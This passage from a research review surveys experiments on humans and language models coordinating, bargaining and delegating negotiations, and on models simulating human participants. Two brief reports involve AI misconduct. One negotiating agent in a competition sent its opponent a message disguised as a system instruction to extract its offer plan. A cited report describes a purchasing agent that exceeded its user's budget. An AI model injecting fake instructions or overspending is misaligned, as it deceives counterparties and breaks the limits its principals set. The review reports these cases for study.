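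Participants felt better understood when the model inferred their plans, but their scores did not rise significantly. In an earlier check with a scripted teammate, the version that made these inferences averaged 136 points, compared with 115.5 for the other version. Each version had played only ten games, and the scores varied so much that chance could explain the difference, though Zhang and colleagues treated it as conclusive. Either the advantage was not real or it did not carry over from the scripted teammate to people.

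A follow-up, *Leveraging Dual Process Theory in Language Agent Framework* (2025), compares results with scripted and human partners more fully. Its agent keeps acting on simple rules while the language model reasons in the background. The researchers tested it with and without inferences about the partner, alongside two standard agent designs, ReAct and Reflexion. The human results come from 68 students, 36 in the first kitchen and 32 in the second. All the scores below are for agents running on GPT-4o mini.

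| Agent | With scripts, first kitchen | With people, first kitchen | With people, second kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ReAct** | −7 | 99 | 115 |
| **Reflexion** | 6 | 98 | 120 |
| **New agent, no inferences** | 50 | 103 | 152 |
| **New agent, with inferences** | 53 | 112 | 161 |

In the first kitchen, the best agent beat ReAct by about 60 points with scripted partners but by only about 13 with people. Each scripted partner could do only one job, such as preparing beef, while a person could take over whatever the agent neglected. The researchers also say they strengthened the two standard designs for the human sessions, which may account for part of the change. Anyone relying on the scripted tests alone would still have greatly overestimated how much the choice of agent matters to a human partner in that kitchen.

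Inferring the person's plans added eight or nine points in each kitchen. The researchers call this a significant improvement, but the margins of error are wide enough that the gain could be due to chance. In the second kitchen, participants preferred the version that didn't infer their plans.

A team can score highly without coordinating well. In the Overcooked experiments in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), pairs of people improved from game to game as they developed shared strategies. Teams of a person and an AI stayed at about the same level because the AI could do most of the work alone. The people in those teams may also have been learning, but the score couldn't show it. A kitchen with a barrier that makes the partners rely on each other avoids this problem, as would reporting what each partner could achieve alone.

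Researchers have continued to run cooking experiments in 2026, though not always with both a language model and live people. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) had 73 people play with agents trained specifically for the game. *Distilling LLM Reasoning into an Interpretable Policy Tree for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) returns to the idea of predicting the partner's behaviour before acting. A language model writes one set of rules for the predictions and another for the agent's own actions. The main comparison pairs the agent with trained agents and a program that imitates human play.

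### A partner or a helper?

Office tasks are closer to how most people use language models, but they are often weaker tests of coordination. In *Collaborative Gym* (2024), Shao, Samuel and colleagues had 99 people work with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions. The pairs planned trips, wrote literature reviews or analysed data, and both partners could send messages and edit the shared work at any time.

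People preferred the work they produced with an agent to what an agent produced alone from their initial request in 86 per cent of travel plans, 74 per cent of data analyses and 66 per cent of research overviews. They may have preferred the joint work partly because they helped to make it. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of communication, because people could edit the work directly as well as talk to the agent.

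This mainly tests how well an agent helps a user. The user decides what counts as a good holiday, and the agent has no preferences of its own to reconcile with the user's. But the two still had to coordinate their work. Shao and colleagues found communication failures in 65 per cent of the sessions, such as an agent not reporting what it was doing, and failures to keep track of the situation in 40 per cent.

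People made up for many of the agent's failures. Every session with a person produced a finished result, but when another language model played the user, with a limit of 30 steps, the agent finished only about 74 per cent of travel plans. In a smaller comparison, 20 professionals tried the system with and without strict turn-taking, and 70 per cent preferred being able to act at any time.

Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, included pairs of people, which most of these studies lack. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with a GPT-4o agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each team had 40 minutes and a shared workspace for chatting, writing text and choosing images. Ju and Aral didn't tell participants whether their partner was a person or an AI until afterwards, but 94.5 per cent of those working with the AI guessed correctly,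 compared with only 57.4 per cent of those working with a person.

People working with the AI produced 50 per cent more advertisements each than people in human pairs, roughly 5.8 compared with 3.8. A human pair still produced more in total, about 7.6. One difference in procedure favoured the AI teams, because both people in a human pair had to confirm each advertisement, whereas people working with the AI didn't have to coordinate submission with it. Because nobody worked alone, the experiment can't show whether the AI made people more productive or a second person slowed them down.

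Independent raters scored the AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. Ju and Aral then ran about 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where people saw them 4.9 million times. The two kinds of team did equally well on clicks, cost per click and the time readers spent on the report.

People sent 56 per cent more messages to the AI than to a human partner, and more of these were about the task and fewer were social. They left 58 per cent of the writing to the AI, while human pairs split it evenly. This looks more like managing an assistant than coordinating with an equal. The task lies between the two, since the AI could act without orders but had no stake in the result and could not veto it.

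Ju and Aral write in their abstract that task-oriented messages "produced higher productivity" in the AI teams. However, they did not randomise how people communicated, and they acknowledge elsewhere that this part of the analysis is correlational. The estimated link is also tiny. According to their coefficients, a person in an AI team who wrote only about the task would produce about half an advertisement more than one who never mentioned it. In human pairs, writing only about the task is associated with about four fewer advertisements.

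## How do people bargain with language models, and through them?

Unlike the people who made advertisements with an AI partner, bargainers have something to divide. They gain only if they agree, but every agreement also settles how much each of them gets. A language model can bargain with a person or on a person's behalf, perhaps with a model that represents somebody else.

### Measuring a bargain

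Suppose a student wants to sell a bicycle that a shop would buy for £60, and a stranger who wants to buy it could get a similar one elsewhere for £100. Any price between £60 and £100 leaves both better off than walking away. The £40 difference is the surplus, the total that the two gain by trading. At a price of £70, the seller gains £10, or 25 per cent of the surplus, and the buyer gains £30, or 75 per cent.

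The agreement rate, which is the proportion of negotiations that end in a deal, matters as much as the share. A buyer who values an item at £100 and insists on paying £65 gains £35 from each deal, but averages only £17.50 per negotiation if half of sellers agree. If the same buyer paid £80 and reached a deal 95 per cent of the time, the average would be £19. Looking only at completed deals would make the £65 strategy seem better.

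The surplus can also grow when the buyer and seller negotiate over more than the price. If getting the bicycle today is worth an extra £10 to the buyer, and the seller would accept £2 for the trouble of handing it over today, agreeing to a handover today adds £8 to the surplus. Negotiators often miss such terms because they don't want to reveal what they care about.

### People facing a model

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) had 78 people, most of them undergraduates, bargain over 100 points in a laboratory at the University of Osaka. Player 1 makes an offer. If Player 2 refuses it, Player 2 makes a counteroffer, and if Player 1 refuses that, Player 1 makes a final offer. If Player 2 refuses the final offer, both get nothing. Each new stage multiplies Player 1's points by 0.6 and Player 2's by 0.4.

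Players who cared only about money could work backwards to find the right opening offer. At the last stage, Player 2 would accept almost nothing, so Player 1 could take nearly all 100 points, worth 36 after two delays. At the second stage, Player 2 would therefore have to offer 60 points, because 60 × 0.6 = 36. Player 2 would keep 40, worth 40 × 0.4 = 16 after one delay. So an opening offer of 16 should be enough, but almost nobody offered so little.

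Each participant played ten rounds in one of three treatments, with 26 people in each. In the first, people bargained with one another. In the second, they bargained with OpenAI's GPT-5.4, knowing that its points would not affect anyone's pay. In the third, they also bargained with GPT-5.4, but its points could benefit a person, because half the time a participant's pay came from the points that an AI agent had earned in the same role against somebody else.

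| | Opponent: a person | GPT-5.4, points go to nobody | GPT-5.4, points may go to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| People's acceptance of opening offers below 50 | 85% | 86% | 98% |
| Agreement at the first stage | 88% | 85% | 91% |
| No agreement | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |
| Average points for people as Player 1 | 51.4 | 56.3 | 55.7 |
| Average points for people as Player 2 | 38.0 | 36.7 | 40.2 |

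People offered the model about 3.5 points less than they offered one another, and they proposed an equal split in 9 of 130 opening offers, compared with 27 when bargaining with other people. They were no less willing to accept a low offer from the model. Dvorak and colleagues had found nearly the same pattern with ChatGPT in a single-round ultimatum game. The two experiments used models released more than three years apart, so people's lower offers to models seem not to depend much on how capable the model is.

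Participants did not offer the model more when a person might receive its points, though von Schenk and colleagues had found people more generous to a machine when its money went to someone. The Osaka test was weak because Fu and colleagues told participants only that their own pay might depend on an AI agent's earnings, and left them to infer that the same held for everyone else. Most understood the rule, but many said it had little influence on their decisions.

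It did influence whether they accepted. GPT-5.4 opened with an offer of exactly 40 in 253 of 260 rounds. A person who refused 40 could never come out ahead, since even keeping all 100 points at the second stage would be worth only 40. Refusing was therefore a way to punish the other side, and people evidently became reluctant to punish a program when a fellow participant might lose out. Self-interest can't explain the rise in acceptance, because the payment rule also halved the chance that a participant's own points would count, which reduced what they could expect to lose by refusing.

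GPT-5.4 refused about one in six of the opening offers people made. Its average counteroffer gave the person 58 or 59 points, but after the delay, the person ended up with about 35 points if they accepted, and the model with about 17. In 40 of 41 cases, the model would have got more by accepting the original offer. When people refused each other's offers, they made less generous counteroffers, and most of those rounds ended with neither player earning anything. People in the stronger position thus earned more against the model than against other people, partly because they offered it less and partly because its refusals reduced their earnings less.

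These results come from a small sample. The 130 rounds between people involved the same 26 participants, so a few stubborn ones could account for most of the 11 failures. The comparison also changed with experience, and in the last five rounds people were less willing to accept low offers from other people than from the model. In the questionnaire afterwards, those who had faced the model reported less anger and disappointment than those who had faced people, who more often said they had retaliated against unfair offers.

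Other experiments give conflicting results on whether people tolerate low offers from a machine. Fu and colleagues cite a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues (2025), in which people rejected disadvantageous offers from AI more often than similar offers from people. They also describe a supply-chain experiment by Chen and Huang (2026), in which people played retailers and bargained with language-model suppliers over wholesale price and quantity. Most results resembled those of earlier negotiations between people. The models got higher prices when the retailer bore the risk of unsold stock and the two sides could exchange only structured offers.

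All these participants were amateurs. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) instead tested students who were finishing a negotiation course at an American business school. Each student negotiated in free text with OpenAI's GPT-5, which in some sessions had added software to track the other side's preferences and plan each round. They reached a deal in about 92 per cent of the 89 sessions on the price of a property and about 93 per cent of the 55 sessions on a job offer.

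In the 68 property price negotiations that the researchers analysed for shares of the surplus, students got an average of 39.7 per cent and GPT-5 got the rest. In 40 job negotiations, students got 53.8 per cent, and chance could easily explain the difference from an even split. They had just had a lesson on negotiating over several issues at once, which may have helped them with the job offer. In the property negotiations, the student was always the seller and the model always the buyer. No students played those roles against each other, so the 60–40 split could reflect an advantage of being the buyer as well as the model's skill.

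### Similar totals by different routes

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, studied a game in which three players trade coloured chips. Everyone starts with ten chips of each colour. A green chip is worth 50 cents to everybody, while each player privately values every other colour at between 10 cents and a dollar. If one player values a blue chip at 20 cents and another values it at 90, the first can trade a blue chip for one of the second's green chips, which gains the first player 30 cents and the second 40.

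Players take turns proposing a swap, for nine turns, and the other two privately accept or refuse. If both accept, chance decides which of them trades. The researchers ran 144 games with 216 people in groups of three. They then gave the same chips and valuations to groups of GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and "Bayesian" agents, which are purpose-built programs that revise their estimates of the others' valuations after each response and propose the swap with the highest expected gain.

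No group obtained all of the available surplus. The Bayesian agents got 74–80 per cent of it on average, depending on the number of colours. People and GPT-4o got 54–69 per cent, and Gemini got 42–45 per cent. With three colours, people got 59 per cent and the best language-model groups got 62 per cent.

People and GPT-4o reached these similar totals in different ways. People tended to propose swapping equal numbers of chips, which looks fair but ignores what the chips are worth to each player, and other people often refused. The language models proposed swaps that gained them little or even lost them money, sometimes offering up to five chips for one, and other models usually accepted. This kept the models trading, but it used up chips they could have traded on better terms later.

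People and models played in separate groups, so nobody observed how people respond to a model's offers or how models respond to a person's, both of which would happen in a mixed group. Averaging the two totals would not show how a mixed group would do, because each trade changes which chips remain for later turns.

Each player's share of the surplus is even harder to predict. In a group of three copies of GPT-4o, each copy loses from its own generous offers and gains from those of the other two, so the generosity largely cancels out. If one copy bargained with two people who proposed even swaps, it would give more than it received. The group's total might stay the same while the model, or the person it represented, ended up with much less. Qian and colleagues add that people who recognised that an opponent was yielding might start to demand more.

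*PieArena* compares pairs of people with pairs of models, and also has people negotiate against models. In a job negotiation, Zhu, Cui and colleagues found that 23 pairs of students obtained 87 per cent of the maximum surplus on average, compared with 96 per cent for pairs of GPT-5 and about 80 per cent for pairs of GPT-4.1. These results don't show how GPT-5 would divide the surplus with a person. In the property sessions, where it negotiated with people over price alone, GPT-5 took the larger share.

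### Adviser, coach or delegate

Several of the same researchers used the chip game to study how a model's help affects bargaining. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) had 243 people play three games each in groups of three. Each game offered a different kind of help, always from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. An adviser suggested a move, which the player could change or ignore. A coach commented on a move the player had drafted. A delegate made the move itself, and the player could not veto it. Players decided each turn whether to use the help, and nobody else could see whether they had.

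Afterwards, participants named the kind of help they would want in another game. The table shows their answers alongside the change in the group's surplus, as a percentage of the maximum, from the 53.7 per cent that people obtained without AI in the earlier study. Each estimate of the change has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points.

| Help available | Participants who would choose it again | Change in the group's surplus |
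|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44% | +0.6 |
| Coach | 15% | +2.6 |
| Delegate | 19% | +8.4 |

The other 21 per cent wanted no help. Those who preferred the adviser often said that it let them stay in control.

The gain with delegates is less certain than the abstract suggests. It was statistically significant on its own (p = 0.033), but not after the researchers corrected for three comparisons (p = 0.10). The benchmark groups, which had no help, also came from an earlier experiment, so random assignment supports comparisons between the three kinds of help but not comparisons with having none.

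Zhu, Thain and colleagues explain the result by a "human filter". They argue that the model's proposals created more surplus than people's own, but that people with an adviser or a coach weakened the proposals or ignored them. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. People who asked the adviser for a proposal changed it 29 per cent of the time, and made the trade smaller more often than larger. Only 30.5 per cent of those who consulted the coach about an offer then revised it.

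The trades that players accepted provide a better test.

| Help available | Trades proposed with AI help | Trades proposed without it |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 158, worth $3.20 on average | 157, worth $2.68 |
| Coach | 157, worth $2.90 | 200, worth $2.75 |
| Delegate | 160, worth $3.29 | 186, worth $3.11 |

The trades made with the adviser's help were nearly as numerous and nearly as good as the delegate's, which suggests that people's editing did not spoil the adviser's proposals. Multiplying the number of trades by their average value gives a total of about $926 in the adviser games and $1,105 in the delegate games. Almost nine-tenths of that difference comes from trades that people proposed without help, so people's filtering of the AI's advice cannot directly explain that part.

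People's unaided proposals improved in the delegate games, perhaps partly because of selection. Skilled bargainers may have kept control when the only help available was a delegate they couldn't overrule, while less skilled ones let the delegate bargain for them. The researchers accept that this probably explains part of the improvement. They also suggest that good offers from delegates may have encouraged everyone else to propose better trades, but the adviser games had just as many good AI-assisted trades, and people's unaided proposals didn't improve there. Assigning some players to delegate on every turn would settle the question.

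The estimated gain of 8.4 points may also be too high. In simulations, tables made up entirely of these agents obtained 59.5 per cent of the maximum surplus. People used the delegate for about half of their proposals. If the delegate only replaced human proposals with better ones, the total should have been about halfway between 53.7 and 59.5 per cent, a gain of around 3 points. That smaller gain is within the estimate's margin of error and may be closer to the truth.

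The time limit also favoured the delegate. Players had 60 seconds per turn, and the model took more than ten seconds to respond. Players with an adviser had to read the suggestion and decide in the time that remained, whereas the delegate acted on its own. A negotiation that lasts for days would not have this problem.

It is not clear that people were wrong to prefer the adviser. The researchers deliberately did not tell them that the agent outperformed people. Access to a delegate raised the average individual's surplus by about 16 per cent, but the statistical support for this was weaker than for the group result. In the delegate games, participants who never let the AI propose a trade gained 21.8 per cent of the group's maximum, slightly more than the 20.1 per cent gained by those who did. A participant who saw those figures might reasonably have kept control and hoped that the others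 would delegate.

### A model between the two sides

A model can also serve both parties. In *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, Yang and Nyarko (2026) had 344 people negotiate in pairs over the sale of a fictional web domain. In half of the experiment, the agreement they reached was final. In the other half, GPT-4.1 then interviewed the buyer and seller separately and in confidence, and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted.

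Before the price is fixed, a buyer who urgently needs the domain hides the deadline, because the seller could use it to charge more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely mention the deadline, because the buyer can always keep the original deal, and the seller may turn out to want a quick sale too. Howard Raiffa, who studied negotiation, proposed this procedure in 1985 and called it "post-settlement settlement".

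Pairs adopted the model's proposal 87 per cent of the time. These proposals rarely changed the price and mostly added terms that people's own agreements almost never contained. Participants who had the model's help were more satisfied with the final agreement, by 0.74 points on a seven-point scale. Earlier software for the same purpose had done much worse. In a large study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient agreement improved it. That software calculated its suggestions from preferences people had stated before negotiating, and it made the two sides reopen their talks.

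Because either party could refuse, this experiment comes closer than the others to the 2020 agenda's strict definition of cooperation, in which someone is better off and nobody is worse off. It doesn't prove that the new deals met that definition, because the case did not give each term a fixed monetary value for each side. The evidence that a new deal was better is that both people agreed to it, and some may have trusted a polite and confident proposal too readily. The other pairs had no interview and no second look at their agreement, so those two steps could account for part of the extra satisfaction. A human mediator or a simple checklist might also have produced some of it.

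### Writing the instructions

In *Choose Your Agent*, people could take back control on every turn. Other researchers ask people to write instructions in advance and then let the models bargain alone. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment, a competition modelled on Axelrod's tournaments. It involved 451 agents, 180,098 negotiations and 278 participants from more than 40 countries. In the main round, every agent negotiated with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer.

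Vaccaro and colleagues used another model, GPT-4.5, to rate each set of instructions for warmth (being friendly and understanding of the other side's needs) and dominance (being forceful about one's own). Warm agents earned more than cold ones overall because they reached agreement more often. Among completed deals on several issues, however, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and dominant agents earned more.

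MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026), a press release on the version published in the journal *PNAS*, describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was told to use ruthless tactics. Other agents kept walking away from it. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport and then use what it had learned to get as much value as possible from the deal, and it did well at both.

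The finding is less certain than the number of negotiations makes it seem, because participants chose how warm to make their agents. Those who wrote warm instructions may also have written better instructions in other ways. A stronger test would randomly add or remove friendly sentences and keep the rest of the instructions the same.

It is also uncertain whether warmth would affect a person the same way. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in the press release that to succeed against an AI agent "you may still need to act like a human", but no human negotiated with an agent in the competition. The agents' satisfaction ratings did correlate with human ratings (r = 0.58), which supports using them as a rough measure of satisfaction but doesn't show when a person would accept an offer or walk away. One of the best agents at claiming value used a trick that would probably fail on people.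 It sent a message that looked like a system instruction, asking its opponent to list its offers from first to final and promising that the answer would stay hidden.

Imas, Lee and Misra, in *Agentic Interactions*, compared negotiations between AI agents with negotiations between people over the same used Toyota. For the agent negotiations, participants wrote a "strategic playbook" for an agent that would buy the car and another for an agent that would sell it. The seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, which left a surplus of $4,000 to divide. Participants could test their instructions in simulations as often as they liked, and their bonus depended on how much of the surplus their agents obtained.

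*Agentic Interactions* (2026) reports that negotiation results varied at least as much between agents as between people, even though every participant had the same goal and used the same technology. Each agent faced many opponents, so the researchers could separate its own effect from that of the opponents it happened to face. They found consistent differences between agents that depended on who had written the instructions. The writer's gender and personality helped predict how well an agent did, although the agent was not given this information. Some of these patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between people.

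### Human–AI or AI–AI cooperation?

The 2020 agenda's picture of two human–AI teams suits most of these experiments, but they leave people with very different things to do.

| Experiment | What people decide | Who makes the offers |
|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Every move on one side | A person and a model |
| *Choose Your Agent* | Each turn, whether to use the AI | People and their delegates |
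| Yang and Nyarko | The original deal, and whether to revise it | People, then a neutral model |
| Imas and colleagues | The instructions | Models only |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | The instructions | Models only |

A sensible way to classify these experiments is by who can still respond once bargaining has begun. In the Osaka experiment, a person and a model respond to each other's offers, so this is clearly human–AI cooperation. The chip game with delegates belongs there too, since a delegate could reply to a person's offer, though players couldn't tell when this happened. Like Dvorak's hidden delegation, the chip game therefore can't show how people treat an agent they know about. Yang and Nyarko's pairs bargained with each other, and the model helped them cooperate without being a party to the deal.

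In the two experiments where people only wrote instructions, the bargaining is AI–AI. People do interact with a model beforehand, but as principals directing an assistant, and the models alone work out a deal between parties with different interests. Counting these as mixed studies would add hundreds of human participants to the literature but no observations of a person accepting, refusing or resenting a machine's offer.

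These studies also differ from ordinary model–model studies, in which two models play for points in a laboratory and nobody outside the game gains or loses. In the used-car experiment, each agent's surplus determined a real person's bonus, and that person's abilities affected the result. The competition differs less, because its prizes went only to the top performers.

### Which human choices still affect the result?

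In the used-car experiment, the wording of the instructions mattered most. According to the slides by Imas and colleagues, participants' personal characteristics explained about 17 per cent of the variation in outcomes, while a numerical summary of their instructions explained 63 per cent. Such summaries have many dimensions and can fit some variation by chance, so the second figure may be too high. Better models made little difference to the outcomes. The researchers call the skill of getting an agent to pursue one's aims "machine fluency" and think it could become a new source of inequality.

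In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude interviewed 69 of the company's employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and Claude agents then traded on their behalf for a week without consulting them. In the version of the market whose deals were carried out, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the employees afterwards exchanged the actual goods. Anthropic also ran parallel versions in which it randomly assigned people's agents to run on either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

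For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect. Items from sellers who had asked for aggression sold for about $6 more, but nearly all of that difference came from the higher asking prices these sellers had named in their interviews.

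The two results can both be right because the experiments differ. Imas's participants wrote and tested a complete strategy for one kind of negotiation, while Anthropic's employees were interviewed for less than ten minutes about everything they might trade. A request to negotiate hard also adds little to what a capable model already does. The evidence for the effect of the model is stronger than the evidence on instructions, because Anthropic assigned the models at random, whereas people in both experiments chose their own words.

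Setting a budget may not stop an agent from overspending. Stanford HAI's *The Art of the Automated Negotiation* (2025) describes an agent that exceeded its user's budget. It also reports that buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 per cent more.

People can't correct a poor choice of agent if they don't notice it. Anthropic's employees rated deals by Opus and Haiku as almost equally fair, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a scale where 4 was perfectly balanced. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them. People who bargain directly can see and refuse each offer. The employees could watch two of the four versions of the market on the company's messaging platform, but they couldn't step in, and Anthropic told them how the versions differed only after they had completed the survey.

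## Can models stand in for human players?

Once people have instructed their agents, models can do all the bargaining. Some researchers hope to do without people in other experiments too, by using simulated participants, which are language models prompted to act as human subjects would. If a simulated participant played as a person does, a game between it and a second model would predict how a real person and that second model would interact, at very little cost.

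For the prediction to work, simulated participants have to match people's average choices, the variety among people, and the way people respond to a machine. Groups with the same average can produce different results. Suppose people cooperate in half of their moves against a model that plays tit-for-tat. If half of them always cooperate and the other half always defect, person and model both cooperate in about 50 per cent of rounds. If everyone tosses a coin in each round, both cooperate only when the person has cooperated twice in a row, which happens in 25 per cent of rounds after the first.

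Most human benchmarks can test only the first two requirements, because they come from people who played one another.

### Average choices

The most favourable evidence comes from Cera Palatsi, Martin-Gutierrez and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments*. They rebuilt a 2014 experiment in which more than 500 visitors to a games festival in Barcelona played one-round games against random opponents. Two cooperators always earned 10 points each, and two defectors 5 each. A lone cooperator earned between 0 and 10 points and a lone defector between 5 and 15, giving 11 × 11 = 121 different games. Some are prisoner's dilemmas, some are stag hunts, and in others cooperating is the better move whatever the other player does.

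Three small open models played each game 20 times. The last row of the table shows what game theory predicts for players who care only about their own points. The typical error is the square root of the mean squared difference from people's cooperation rates.

| | Average cooperation | Typical error per game | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 48% | | |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 40% | 18 points | 0.89 |
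| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 57% | 25 points | 0.79 |
| **Mistral 7B** | 72% | 30 points | 0.70 |
| **Game theory** | 50% | 31 points | 0.78 |

Llama, a model from Meta, predicted people's choices clearly better than game theory did, even without invented biographies for the simulated players. But its correlation of 0.89 is less impressive given that a formula using no human data reaches 0.78, since anyone who understands the payoffs will cooperate more when the reward for cooperating is higher. Its error of 18 percentage points is also large compared with the 7-point machine penalty in Dvorak's prisoner's dilemma. Some of the error is due to chance, because with 20 repetitions a model's rate in a single game can easily be off by 10 points.

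When Cera Palatsi and colleagues asked Llama for a one-letter answer, its choices looked almost random. The human pattern appeared only after they rewrote the instructions, asked for step-by-step reasoning and used Qwen to discard answers with faulty arithmetic or logic. They demonstrated each improvement on the same 121 games, so part of the match may come from the tuning. Tuning on half of the games and testing on the other half would have avoided this. They have instead simulated 320 further games that no people have played and preregistered how a human experiment should test the predictions, which will be a much better test than the original 121 games.

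*Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (Gao and Raffo, 2026) suggests the opposite. It compared five small open models with people who had played 100 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma in an experiment published in 2022. In that experiment, 92 people kept the same partner throughout and 96 changed partners. People cooperated about twice as often when they kept the same partner, who could reward them later. None of the models behaved like this.

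| | Same partner | Changing partners |
|---|---|---|
| **People** | 56% | 29% |
| **Phi Mini** | 28% | 50% |
| **Gemma 7B** | 93% | 88% |
| **Qwen 2.5 7B** | 100% | 100% |

The other two models, Falcon and Llama, also cooperated more than people in both conditions. Phi Mini, a Microsoft model, was close to people only on average. It cooperated 39 per cent of the time across the two conditions, compared with 42 per cent for people, but changing partners had opposite effects on the model and on people.

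The study has serious weaknesses. Gao and Raffo ran each model once in each condition and did no statistical tests. In the changing-partner condition, the model played against a copy without any memory, which is not what the people had faced. Cooperation was always "blue", the first option in the prompt, so a model that always picked the first option would look perfectly cooperative. The models also had to answer with a single letter, the format that had made Llama's choices nearly random in the Barcelona games. Qwen had come closest to what game theory predicts in those games, but here the same model cooperated every time. Both the games and the prompts differed, and the prompts could explain much of the conflict between the two studies.

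All these models are small and most date from 2024 or earlier. Newer models do not reliably behave more like people. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, ran 25 models through 38 games. Their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The usual human benchmark of 37 per cent comes from one-round games, but Affonso's models mostly played repeated ones, so the last of ten rounds is a fairer comparison. In that round, 10 to 20 per cent of people usually cooperate, while Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time and Google's Gemini 3 Pro never did.

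Models' behaviour also changes from one release to the next. The cooperation rate of OpenAI's small models fell from 50 to 1.5 per cent over successive releases, while that of Google's Flash models rose from 8 to 57 per cent. A researcher who has matched one version's behaviour to people's would have to repeat the work for the next version.

### Variety

The researchers who ran the Barcelona experiment had sorted its players into five types. About 30 per cent cooperated only when doing so could not leave them behind the other player, 17 per cent always cooperated, and 12 per cent followed no clear rule. Cera Palatsi and colleagues matched the average in each game but did not try to reproduce individual players.

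Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, directly examined variety among players. In one of the study's two games, players try to guess two-thirds of the average guess. A player who starts by assuming an average of 50 guesses 33 after one step of reasoning and 22 after two. Level-k theory describes people as a mixture of players who stop after different numbers of steps. People's guesses average 37 but form several clusters.

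Teo tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each size tended to give the same one or two guesses. The largest gave 44.4 nearly every time, however much randomness Teo allowed in its answers.

The second game was a public goods game for groups of four. In each of ten rounds, each player had 20 tokens, and each token put in the pot returned 0.4 to every member. Teo tried 360 combinations of model size, randomness, compression, training and wording, and compared them with 96 people who played in St Gallen, Switzerland. People's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, or about 8 tokens over the game. The models' contributions rose slightly on average at every size, and the steepest fall in any combination was 0.63 tokens a round.

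Teo measured the overall mismatch between models and people with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance. A distance of 0.4 means that, at the contribution level where the two groups differed most, the shares of players who gave that much or less were 40 percentage points apart. The average distance fell only from 0.41 for the smallest model to 0.40 for the largest, which was 64 times the size.

Adding randomness also failed to reproduce the variety among human players. It spread a model's choices around its most common one but did not produce free riders, generous players or players who wait to see what others do. Pooling models with different settings worked better, raising a measure of relative spread from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. Even then, the pool may have about the right amount of variety but the wrong types of player.

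Teo concludes that the models retrieve a fixed level of cooperation for each kind of game and don't revise it during play. The 32-billion-parameter model gave 1.8 to 3.3 tokens more when the game might continue indefinitely than when it had a known end, but it hardly ever cut its contribution in a round that the prompt identified as the last.

The lack of variety might partly explain why contributions did not decline, however. In human groups, some players free-ride and others then give less. Four copies of one model that all contribute alike have no free rider to respond to. When Teo told the largest model what the others had given on average, it raised its own contribution by about half a token or more for each extra token in that average, much as many people do. A real free rider could therefore set off a decline that never appears among the copies. Placing a model in a group with recorded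 human contributions would test this. Teo's paper is a working draft on one family of models from 2024, so larger and newer models may behave differently.

Simulated users of AI assistants are also too uniform. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulated users with 451 people on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users gave more information at the start and objected less often when something went wrong.

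### Telling a model that its opponent is a machine

The strategies in Anwar and Georgalos's experiment suggest that people may play differently when their partner is a machine. A simulated participant would have to make the same change. The easiest way to check is to tell a model that its partner is a person or a machine and see if its choices change.

Araujo and Uhlig (2026), in *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?*, tested six models in the ultimatum game with sums between $10 and $10,000. Some prompts asked the model to divide money between itself and the other player. In others, a person asked the model for advice on what to offer, which is closer to simulating a human player. The other player was either a person or an AI model. The table, calculated from their regression results, shows how much more the models offered to a person than to an AI, in percentage points of the total sum.

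| Model | When advising a person | When playing for itself |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B version) | +36.6 | +20.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | −39.7 | −7.5 |
| GPT-5 mini | +2.8 | +10.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | +1.4 | +32.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +14.8 | −21.7 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.6 | +15.0 |

In the experiments by Dvorak and by Fu, people offered about 3 points more to a person than to a model. When GPT-5 mini was advising someone, its recommended offers favoured people over models by nearly the same amount. But it recommended giving away only a few per cent of the money, whereas people usually offer around 40 per cent.

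Later models may come closer to the size of human offers. Gu, in *Is AI Becoming More Human?*, repeated the experiment with five consumer chatbots, including ChatGPT and Claude, and all proposed shares within the human range, between 30 and 47 per cent. Models can still produce a sensible average for the wrong reasons. Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026), in *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, found that only five of ten leading models offered more when the other player could reject the offer than when that player could not.

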